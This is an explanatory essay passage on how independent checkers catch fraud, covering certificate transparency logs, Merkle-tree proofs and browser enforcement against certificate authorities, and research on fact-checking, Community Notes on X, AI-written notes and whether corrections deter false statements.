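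A fix also protects only those who install it. After Heartbleed became public, attackers began trying to exploit the flaw in less than a day. The hundred most popular websites were safe within 48 hours, but 3% of the top million encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of machines that were still exposed, those operators installed the fix at a rate 47% higher than a group not yet contacted. That kind of checking takes little effort, and it was useful long after the flaw was discovered.

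Curl has a team, some paying customers and a leader who can tell a good report from a bad one, while xz in 2022 had only Collin, a tired volunteer. A large number of accurate reports would put a maintainer like him under far more pressure than a few rude emails did, and he would have strong reason to welcome a capable stranger who offered to help.

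## Certificate transparency: whether checkers see what everyone else sees

People who read xz's public repository were not checking the same files that Debian built from. People looking for false website certificates once faced a harder version of this problem, because a forger could show a certificate only to his victims. Engineers have largely solved it with *certificate transparency*, a system of public logs that list nearly every certificate a browser will accept. It is probably the best working example of a few checkers protecting everyone.

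### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When someone types in her bank's web address, her browser has to make sure that the machine that answers belongs to the bank. The bank's server sends a *certificate* like the ministry's, except that it ties the public key to a domain name. A *certificate authority* signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate if the authority is on its list of trusted authorities.

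That list is long, and in general any authority on it can sign for any website. In *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, Li, Lin and colleagues counted 341 root certificates, the starting points for this trust, on the lists of Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla in October 2020. Even if the bank chose its own authority carefully, a careless one elsewhere can still put its customers at risk.

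In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. One of these let them impersonate Gmail, according to the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare. Investigators later traced its use to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google could not have found this certificate by checking its own website, because the attackers showed it only to the people they were spying on. It was discovered because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's real keys and warned an Iranian user, who asked about the warning on a help forum. DigiNotar had known of the break-in for over a month without telling the public. Browser makers stopped trusting it, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

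Most websites had no such list built into anyone's browser, so the same attack on a bank might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### How a certificate gets into the logs

Today an authority that wants browsers to accept its certificates normally goes through these steps:

1. It drafts a *precertificate*, which contains the details of the certificate it is about to issue, and sends it to several public logs.
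2. Each log's server returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the entry within a set time, often 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
4. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps and refuses to load the site if there are too few.
5. Monitors download the logs and tell domain owners about new certificates in their names.

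Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires the timestamps inside a certificate to come from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. At least two organisations must run those logs. Chrome stops enforcing these rules after 70 days without an update. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) counts over a dozen log services, most of them run by certificate authorities.

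Because of step 4, a forger who wants to fool a browser must first put evidence of the forgery on public record. But log operators don't check whether the bank asked for the certificate, and as Li and colleagues point out, browsers accept a fraudulent certificate once it has its timestamps. The bank can use the logs to discover the forgery, but the attack can continue until it does.

### Checking a log without reading all of it

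The logs hold billions of entries. Each log's operator arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*, which summarizes the whole list in a single hash, so that people can check the log quickly.

In a log with eight entries, for example, the server hashes each entry, then joins the eight hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, then one. Changing a single letter in any entry changes this top hash, which the operator signs and publishes.

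Suppose the bank wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The server sends it three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1–2 and one for entries 5–8. The bank hashes entry 3 itself and works upwards:

- its own hash and the hash for entry 4 give the hash for entries 3–4;
- that and the hash for entries 1–2 give the hash for entries 1–4;
- that and the hash for entries 5–8 give the top hash.

If the result matches the signed top hash, entry 3 is in the log. This is an *inclusion proof*. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

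A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries and never altered or removed any. Say a monitor saved the top hash when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The server sends the hash for entries 5–8. The monitor combines this with the hash it saved, and the result should be the new top hash. If the operator had secretly deleted entry 2 in the meantime, the two would no longer fit. (Less tidy sizes need a few more hashes.)

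### One tree for the monitors, another for the victim

Both proofs apply only to the tree the checker sees. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with a forged certificate for the bank and one without, then show the first to the victim and the second to the monitors. Both trees would pass every test. This is called a split view, and it would bring back the situation of 2011.

The operator would be taking a risk, because it has signed two top hashes that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone who obtained both could prove the fraud. But the victim has one and the monitors have the other, and they have no particular reason to compare them.

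A dishonest operator could do this with much less effort by signing a timestamp and never adding the certificate to any tree. Browsers mostly check only the timestamps. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK* that a browser that asked the log about every certificate would reveal its user's browsing history. The main obstacle to this attack is Chrome's two-operator rule, which means that an attacker needs a corrupt or hacked certificate authority and two dishonest logs. Since authorities run most of the logs, one company could supply both the certificate and the first timestamp.

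Engineers have tried several ways to compare the two views. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed that browsers, websites and auditors share what each had seen from the logs. The draft expired in July 2018, and no major browser adopted it. For years Chrome used a simpler rule, which required one of the timestamps to come from a log that Google ran. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome dropped the rule in April 2022, a year after it had started spot checks.

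In these spot checks, Chrome picks a small share of connections and looks up a timestamp with Google, in a way meant to hide which website the user visited. If Google has no record of a certificate that should be in a log, Chrome sends Google the certificate and the site's name. A Chrome engineer describes this in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, a discussion started by Wang (2022), and adds that users who switch off Chrome's Safe Browsing protection don't get these checks. Some other browsers don't do them at all, according to Heimberger's *SCT Auditing*.

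Chrome's engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*) that they sample one in 10,000 connections. If a forged certificate missing from the logs appeared in 300,000 connections, as the false Google one might have, Chrome would almost certainly sample at least one of them. If an attacker used the certificate on one journalist for 100 connections, the chance would be about 1%. The engineers have caught unlogged certificates this way, most recently after a log missed its deadline, but Joe DeBlasio, one of the engineers, wrote that the check "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack".

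Sampling more connections would reduce users' privacy. Lehmkuhl calculated that, because most people visit the same popular sites, Google could already narrow a typical lookup to about two likely candidates. DeBlasio agreed that this ruled out a higher sampling rate under the present method, though he thought the existing loss of privacy was small.

*Witnesses* are a more thorough defence. A witness is an independent computer that signs a log's top hash only after confirming that the hash is consistent with the last one it signed. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and browsers require signatures from 12. Two conflicting trees would need 24 signatures in total, so at least nine witnesses would have to sign both. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 such devices are in use around the world. The devices have separate custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind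 the whole network. The logs named in the article mostly cover software and do not include the web's certificate logs. According to transparency.dev, the team was still preparing its production witness in 2026.

Google wants to build the check into a new kind of certificate. According to its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), nobody will be able to issue one without including it in a public tree. The certificate will carry its own inclusion proof, and transparency.dev describes a design in which browsers also look for signatures from witnesses or from mirrors, which keep copies of the log. Chrome is testing the format with Cloudflare and plans to bring in some log operators in early 2027 and more authorities from the third quarter. For now, web users depend on the two-operator rule, Chrome's small sample, and Google's own tests of whether logs are "consistent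 from every point of view", as its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires.

### Browser makers as enforcers

A certificate authority has very little left to sell if its certificates produce a warning page in Chrome. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) allows Google, at its sole discretion, to remove an authority or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts. To avoid breaking existing websites, Google can set a cut-off date, after which Chrome rejects the authority's new certificates but accepts the older ones until they expire.

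In September 2015 Google noticed in the logs that Thawte had issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Thawte was a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said the precertificate was a test, dismissed some employees and reported 23 test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate.

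In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring company called SSLMate, found another batch of improper certificates. The resulting inquiry led to Symantec's partners, and Google concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec disputed that number, but Chrome phased out its trust in Symantec's old certificates during 2018. By then Symantec had sold the business to its competitor DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and a stake in DigiCert.

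With that much to lose, an authority should be deterred by even a small chance of exposure. If a false certificate were worth $1 million to it and exposure would cost it $950 million, the break-even formula gives a threshold of about a 0.1% chance of exposure. Symantec's failings looked like carelessness, but the same threat also gives an authority good reason to be careful. It deters hackers much less, since whoever broke into DigiNotar apparently went unpunished even though the company went bankrupt.

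More recently, browser makers have punished authorities not only for their mistakes but also for how they respond to them. In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. It cited compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Authorities that break the rules must normally publish an incident report and answer questions from anyone who asks.

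One persistent outsider can do a lot in such a system. In December 2025 Ayer searched his company's copy of the logs and found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, mostly because the authorities had used logs that were not yet widely recognised. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) reports that five had fixed the problem. The others had all issued more broken certificates in the previous two days, a week after his first public warning. The authorities did not have to file incident reports, because failing to meet the browsers' logging requirements did not count as breaking a rule. The browsers had protected their users automatically, but Ayer's finding put little pressure on the authorities.

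It is hard to tell whether false certificates have become rarer, because nobody could count them before the logs existed. The best evidence is about technical errors. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar et al., 2018) found that the share of certificates breaking technical rules had fallen sharply since 2012, to 0.02% in 2017. But a certificate can follow every technical rule and still belong to an impostor. The fall also came before Chrome made logging compulsory for all new certificates in April 2018, and was largely due to a few big authorities that made hardly any mistakes. The logs may have helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

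### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* is illustrated with a laser writing on the moon, "but nobody's looking". Something similar happened to Cloudflare, although it had better monitoring tools than almost anyone.

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to find websites. Someone able to impersonate it could see which sites people look up and send them to the wrong ones. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina later said they were for internal tests and that the addresses had been entered incorrectly. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says there is no evidence that anyone used them in an attack. Chrome, Apple,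 Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did.

All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs logs and a monitor that warns customers about false certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons for missing the ones for its own service. First, the monitor failed to send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Second, Cloudflare had not set up enough filtering, and it owns too many names for its staff to keep up with reviewing alerts by hand. Third, because the alerts were noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

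Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them, so someone there presumably noticed something was wrong. Cloudflare heard about the problem only after outsiders found the certificates, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

| Time (UTC), September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News |
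| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a private report and misroutes it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | It receives a second private report and misroutes that too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Someone writes to a public mailing list about certificate transparency |
| 3 September, 11:33 | Cloudflare replies on the list that it is investigating |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
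| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina has revoked the last of them |

The certificates were removed less than 20 hours after the right people at Cloudflare read the message. A stranger had found them without needing access or permission, and one public post was enough to start the response. This is what we would expect if the claim about the reporter is right.

The 18 months before that are harder to reconcile with it. Cloudflare had a strong motive to check and ran its own monitor, so anyone would have assumed it was watching. The private reports also show that a correct finding can reach the right company but not the people there who can act on it. One of the certificates stayed unrevoked for more than three months, which would have given a real attacker plenty of time to use it.

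Cloudflare also admits that the discovery was lucky. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most of the programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1 accept them, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in most of those programs. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required every authority that Chrome trusts to log a precertificate before issuing the certificate, and DigiCert (2026) said it would log even its test certificates from that month. The rule would not have applied to Fina, because Chrome never trusted it.

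After the incident, Cloudflare searched the logs for certificates in all its other names and found no more unauthorised ones.

### Who checks the monitors

Few domain owners could search the logs without help. Li and colleagues estimate that in 2018 even the smallest useful set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Ayer's company needed a 51-terabyte database by the end of 2025. Nearly everyone therefore relies on a handful of monitoring services, and domain owners won't learn of a logged certificate that their service misses.

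Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018 and January 2019. They asked each one for all the valid certificates of 6,000 websites, which produced 3,000,431 records, and combined the answers into a reference list. For the thousand most popular sites, the best service missed 12.6% of the certificates on that list and the worst missed 52.3%. The services missed a much smaller share for smaller sites, which have fewer certificates to track.

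Ayer, whose service supposedly missed 47.1%, disputes this. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a public mailing list whether the findings were a serious problem. Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's multi-page answers, that some of the "missing" certificates came from authorities that browsers don't trust, and that the researchers had never shown him a valid certificate that was missing. He has a product to defend, but his objections are specific, and a later study partly supports him.

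That study, by a team that included several of the same researchers, followed six services for 52 days in early 2020. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues found that the services missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of certificates at some point in the trial. Much of this was delay, and Ayer's service and another called crt.sh eventually returned every certificate. Most late certificates appeared on Ayer's service within two days, but one competitor often took weeks. Facebook's monitor missed the most, mainly because of a fault in how it divided long answers into pages. The researchers identified 14 potential faults in all.

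Some of these services have since changed or closed, so the percentages are a poor guide to monitors today. The type of fault may matter more. One service treated capital and small letters as different, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although a browser treats them as the same address. Honest websites seldom use such names, so the fault would barely affect the average, even though an attacker who knew about it would exploit it every time.

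Sun and colleagues note that certificate transparency has auditors to check the logs but nobody to check the monitors. They propose "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and compare the results. These comparisons revealed most of the faults their prototype found, with little overhead. A domain owner can get some of the same protection by subscribing to two monitoring services built by different companies.

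### Why certificates are easier to police than videos

Certificate transparency gives everyone one public record to check, and browsers make sure that fake certificates end up in it by rejecting any certificate without the required timestamps. This is practical because almost any honest website can get a certificate that has them. A social network that rejected every video missing from a public log would also reject most genuine footage.

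The bank also knows exactly which certificates it ordered, so it needs no expertise to spot a false one. A program can compare the bank's list with the log without anyone judging a speaker's face or voice. A minister can do something similar for his official speeches, but nobody keeps a complete list of what he has said in private.

Finally, a certificate authority is an identifiable business, and a few browser makers can put it out of business without going to court. The maker of a forged video may be anonymous and have no business to lose, and no company controls whether people watch the video. Concentrating power in a few browser makers is also risky, because an authority that Google removes by mistake has no obvious way to appeal. So far, browser makers have had good reason to use this power carefully, because each removal also inconveniences their own users.

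## Fact-checking: whether it reaches audiences and whether speakers fear it

Fact-checkers can publish a finding that a speech is forged, but they can't block the speech the way Chrome blocks a false certificate. The finding corrects only the viewers it reaches and deters only speakers who expect it to harm them. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly for false claims by politicians and social media users, which are much more common than forged recordings.

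### Who read the fact-checks in 2016

The most direct evidence on reach comes from people's browsing histories. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, recorded which pages 2,525 Americans opened in the last weeks of the campaign and the week after the vote. They estimate that 44.3% of Americans opened an article on an untrustworthy site, 25.3% visited one of four national fact-checking sites, and 18.6% did both. That means 42% of the people who visited untrustworthy sites also visited a fact-checking site. (A press release about the study, *Exposure to 'fake news' during the 2016 US election has been overstated* (2020), gives 44%.)

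Fact-checkers reach readers of untrustworthy sites better than one might expect. These readers were more likely to visit a fact-checker than people who never opened such a site, of whom only 12% did. This may be because some people read a lot of political news of all kinds.

But they hardly ever read a fact-check of the false article they had opened. The researchers could match such an article to a published fact-check for 111 participants, and only three of them read that fact-check. At that rate, 27,000 of the million people who saw the minister's forged speech would read the reporter's debunking. Few people looked for confirmation themselves. They went to Google within 30 seconds after just 2% of visits to untrustworthy sites, half as often as after visits to ordinary news sites.

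The true reach was probably somewhat higher, because the study covered laptops and desktop computers but not phones, and would not have counted anyone who heard the correction on television or saw it in a headline on Facebook. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only three cases. But even if the real figure were five times as high, more than 85% of those readers would not have seen the correction.

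The audience for false stories was also concentrated. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites, so a correction that reached all Americans equally would have gone mostly to people who read few such stories. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found that older adults and conservatives were still the most likely to visit these sites in 2020, though they visited less than in 2016.

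People who do see a fact-check often act on it. *Replication Report* (2023) reanalysed an experiment by Henry and colleagues on claims by right-wing populists before the 2019 European elections in France, and reproduced the finding that seeing a fact-check made people about 45% less likely to share the false statements. The problem in 2016 seems to have been that fact-checks didn't reach their audience.

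### How Community Notes chooses which notes to show

An obvious remedy is to put the correction directly under the false post. The social network X, formerly Twitter, does this with Community Notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 analysis by an American think tank, and University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describe the procedure:

1. A volunteer writes a short note on a post she considers misleading, usually with a link to a source. At this stage only other contributors can see it.
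2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. An algorithm infers each rater's political position from the pattern of ratings.
4. The algorithm scores the note, discounting support that comes from one side only. If the score reaches 0.4, X displays the note to everyone.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes. A partisan note wins over 95% of the left and 5% of the right, so 77 people find it helpful. A plainer note wins over 70% of each side, so 70 people do. In a simplified version of the model,

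rating = baseline + helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

In this example, left-leaning raters are at −1, right-leaning raters are at +1, and the baseline is 0.2. The partisan note's ratings fit a slant of −0.45 and a helpfulness of 0.3, so X keeps it hidden. The plainer note's ratings fit a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5, so X displays it, although fewer people voted for it.

The real system adds more filters, including one that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. All this makes it hard for one camp to take over the notes, but it also means that an accurate, well-sourced and popular note may never appear because one side dislikes it.

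### How many notes appear, and when

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed all 1.76 million Community Notes that volunteers had submitted on X by March 2025. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, reports that over nine in ten never reached the public. The published share of English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025.

These figures make the system look worse than it is, because an unpublished note may be wrong, unnecessary or a duplicate of another note on the same post. In a comment to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, DDIA (2025) noted that the most prolific English-language contributor appeared to be a bot. It had submitted more than 43,000 notes, mainly about cryptocurrency scams, and X published 3.1% of them.

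A better test starts with false posts and counts how many get a note. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which together had more than 111 million views. Only 10% carried a visible note, and the median wait for one was 46 hours. They also reviewed the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 US elections and judged 11 accurate and necessary, but X had published only two. In both samples, some volunteers had identified falsehoods and written notes about them that X did not publish.

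Notes that do appear are usually late. De la Fuente and colleagues measured a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note across a year of posts. R Street's lower figure of about six hours counts only from when the note is written. Reposting peaks early. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that posts whose proposed notes never appeared took an average of 5.75 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

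### What a displayed note does to a post

To estimate a note's effect, researchers need to know how the post would have spread without it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined the histories of several posts without a displayed note into a composite that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, then compared the post with the composite over the next 48 hours.

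| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two columns differ because of the delay before a note appears. The average post would have had about 2,234 reposts without a note, and three-quarters of those came before the note appeared. The note prevented 259 of the remaining reposts, or nearly half.

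Chuai and colleagues compared matched pairs of posts and found a larger effect, with 62% fewer reposts in the hours after a note. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Slaughter and colleagues collected their data in the spring of 2023, while Chuai and colleagues' data ran until June 2024 and showed the effect growing over that period. Chuai and colleagues also found that earlier notes worked better while they were displayed. Notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68%, compared with 46% for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours.

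Notes work well on the people who see them, but the author of a false post still keeps about 88% of its reposts. Many false posts never get a note. If one in ten does, as in the hurricane sample, notes prevent only about 1% of all reposts of false posts. That gives someone who only wants reach little reason to stop.

### AI systems that write notes

In September 2025, AI systems also started writing notes. They write about posts that users have flagged. X labels their notes as AI-made, and human volunteers rate them like any others. R Street counted 24 active AI accounts in the first seven months. They wrote 31,464 notes, which made up 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those X displayed. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. On political posts, where agreement is hardest to reach, it displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones.

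*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports on an AI note writer that its researchers built and ran on X. To account for the possibility that AI writers picked easier posts, it compares ratings from people who rated every note on the same post. The AI notes still scored significantly higher than human-written ones, and they did better with raters across the political spectrum.

The main weakness of AI notes is that some are written for posts that don't need them. Raters gave this reason for half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes. Some notes corrected jokes, including one that identified where a meme character came from when the post was making a pop-culture joke.

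Rating notes has always been a bottleneck too. On average, volunteers submitted 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one. R Street found 7,040 AI notes that lacked enough ratings, and estimates that 6,193 of them would have appeared if volunteers had rated them, doubling the number of AI notes displayed. This assumes that the neglected notes were as good as the others, but volunteers may have skipped some for good reason. The curl project has a similar problem, because AI systems find bugs faster than its maintainers can judge them.

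R Street suggests adding AI raters trained on the past ratings of people with different politics. An AI rater's vote would count for less than a person's. This would clear the queue faster, but it would also change what a note means, because some notes would appear partly because AI raters predicted that people on both sides would find them helpful, before enough people had said so.

AI's share has since grown quickly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a September paper on X's system, cites a report by Indicator that eight AI bots now write half of all notes, but says that human contributors still decide which notes appear. The bots can cover far more posts than volunteers can, but they are not equivalent to thousands of independent checkers, because any that run on the same model or search the same sources will tend to miss the same fakes.

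### Warning letters to state legislators

A fact-check that few voters read could still frighten a politician, because an opponent or a newspaper might use it against them. Campaigns have not always admitted to this fear. In 2012, a pollster for a US presidential candidate said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers."

That autumn, Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether less prominent politicians felt the same. They chose 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner, and randomly divided them into three groups. Before the election, one group received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and lose them votes. The letters included examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another group received letters saying only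 that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy. The third group received no letters.

Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse, or whose accuracy was questioned in the press. This happened to 1.3% of those who had been warned and 2.8% of everyone else. The letter about accuracy research made no clear difference, so knowing that researchers were watching doesn't explain the result.

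The fall of more than half rests on only 27 cases, five among the legislators who received warnings and 22 among the others. Three more cases in the warned group would have raised its rate to about 2.1% and removed half of the gap. The statistical test was also one-sided, so it tested only for an effect in the expected direction. It gave a 2.8% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double that, to just above the usual 5% limit.

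Because the letters were randomly assigned, the experiment can show whether the warnings had an effect, but not what would happen if PolitiFact closed, since PolitiFact was active in all nine states. It also counted public criticism rather than false statements. The legislators got as much press coverage as before, but they may have switched to claims that nobody could check, a possibility that Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge but did not test.

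The legislators faced little actual risk. In about ten weeks of campaigning, PolitiFact gave a bad rating to only 18 of the 1,169. Any effect the letters had probably came from making that small risk feel larger, and a legislator who went a few years without being caught might stop worrying. A 2022 conceptual replication, which tested the same idea in a different way, found only limited evidence for it.

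### Fact-checking Italian politicians at random

In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) studied what politicians do after an actual fact-check. Fact-checkers choose their targets, so comparing the politicians they criticise with those they leave alone would be misleading. The researchers therefore persuaded Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, to choose its targets at random.

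Researchers followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all their statements carried by the main news agencies. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had said something false the week before, then one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica published its check the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. Online advertisements shown around the parliament building publicized the check to the other members, so that everyone would know fact-checkers were active.

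The ten politicians averaged 0.67 false statements a week before the experiment. After a check, the weekly number fell by 0.38 compared with the others, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the draw included only politicians who had just said something false, and someone who has had an unusually bad week tends to do better the next. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared the ten only with others in the same draw, the fall was 0.27, still about 40% of the original rate. Ten politicians is a very small sample, but a pilot and a further study without random selection gave similar results. Across all three, 20 of 86 politicians were caught.

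The number of correct statements hardly changed, so the politicians were not replacing false statements with true ones. They spoke somewhat less, and more of what they said was impossible to verify. For example, a politician caught claiming that unemployment has doubled might say next time that families are suffering, which no fact-checker can refute.

Mattozzi and colleagues think the public still gains if vague statements persuade people less than false ones do. They also worry that vagueness weakens accountability, because it is harder for voters to hold a politician to a vague statement than to a specific figure. Vagueness matters to the argument about checkers because a speaker who fears exposure can avoid it by making statements that no check can settle.

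Another result is more damaging to that argument. Politicians in the same party, chamber or parliamentary committee as someone Pagella Politica had caught did not become more careful. Deterrence is supposed to work on people nobody has caught yet, but here it seems to have worked only on those who had just been embarrassed. The study can't rule out wider deterrence, because all 55 politicians had lived with Pagella Politica for years and may already have been more careful because of it. Measuring that effect would require a comparable parliament with no fact-checkers.

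### What being caught costs on X

Some social media authors delete a post after it receives a public note, which is the first sign that notes hurt them. The Rochester article describes a study of 264,600 posts that used the 0.4 threshold as a natural experiment. Notes that score just above the threshold are shown publicly and those just below it stay hidden, though their quality is probably about the same. Authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with a public note. Verified users, whose accounts carry a blue tick, were particularly quick to delete, which the researchers attribute to concern for their reputation.

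Chuai and colleagues found a larger difference. Users deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of those without. The threshold comparison is more convincing evidence that notes cause deletions, since posts that attract a displayed note may be worse in other ways too. Either way, most users leave the post up. Those who delete it lose little, because by then it has usually had most of its reposts.

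Losing followers would hurt speakers more. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts. They compared the change in accounts' growth after a note appeared with the change at accounts that had no visible note at that point. The average effect on daily growth was an increase of 0.01 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a reduction in growth of up to 0.14 points, or 140 followers a day for an account with 100,000.

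Some large accounts grew slightly more slowly after a note that arrived on the same day, but this effect did not appear in every version of the analysis. Bobek and Pröllochs suggest that people follow an account because they like its politics or its company, and that accuracy matters less to them. They cite earlier experiments in which fact-checks made people doubt a claim without thinking less of the politician who made it.

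### Repeat offenders and anonymous accounts

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) covers 19,854 accounts and nearly 12 million posts, and finds no overall drop in misleading posts after users received a fact-checking note. The accounts that had posted the most misleading content beforehand went on to post more of it. Bobek and Pröllochs left out the 1.8% of users who had received more than ten notes, so their study provides little evidence about the worst offenders.

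Some speakers ask their followers to vote down notes on their posts. Jackson Hinkle, a political influencer, had received more notes than all but 11 other authors in the data that de la Fuente and colleagues examined. He made this request 24 times in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note. In another case, someone with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, then asked them to vote against the note. The note received a surge of unhelpful ratings within an hour and later disappeared. Columbia Journalism Review has also reported on accounts that make such requests.

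In the Italian study, by contrast, politicians whom Pagella Politica had already caught in the previous year reacted more strongly to a new fact-check than the others did. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that each further exposure does a politician more harm than the last. But only two of the ten politicians were in that group, far too few to settle the question.

There is much less evidence on anonymous accounts. Studies usually rely on the blue tick to identify them, but X has sold it to subscribers since late 2022, so it is a poor guide to whether people use their real names. Bobek and Pröllochs studied only accounts with more than 500 followers that a tracking service already covered, which excludes most throwaway accounts. In theory, throwaway accounts should be the hardest to deter because their owners can abandon them and start again. Notes may still limit the damage these accounts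 do. Chuai and colleagues found that a note reduced later reposts by 74% for unverified authors and 59% for verified ones, perhaps because people have less loyalty to accounts they don't know.

However, a real name isn't enough to make someone careful. Hinkle, for example, is well known and posts under his own name. It seems to matter more whether the people a speaker depends on object to falsehoods. A middle-ranking member of parliament depends on party leaders, journalists and future employers, some of whom presumably do. An influencer depends on followers, who mostly stay after a correction and may even help to remove it. Whoever forged the minister's speech depends on none of these people, so a fact-check can do little to him unless somebody identifies him.

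### Professional fact-checkers since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its outside fact-checking programme in the United States. Facebook, Instagram and Threads switched to user-written notes that April, using the algorithm X had published. YouTube had begun testing a similar feature in 2024, and TikTok added one in 2025 but kept its professional fact-checkers. By December 2025 Meta was considering expanding the notes more widely, according to the Jena Institute for Democracy and Civil Society's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025).

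R Street sees the success of notes as an argument against European rules that give approved fact-checkers a formal role. Notes cover many things professionals would never get to, such as scams and misleading advertisements, and people of different politics trust them. But they are a poor substitute for professional fact-checking on the most divisive subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues found that nearly half of the published notes they analysed were about lighter topics such as entertainment, and that claims of a stolen election were less likely to get a note than theories about the moon landing or a flat earth. Professional fact-checkers concentrate on politics, and they don't need both sides to agree before they publish.

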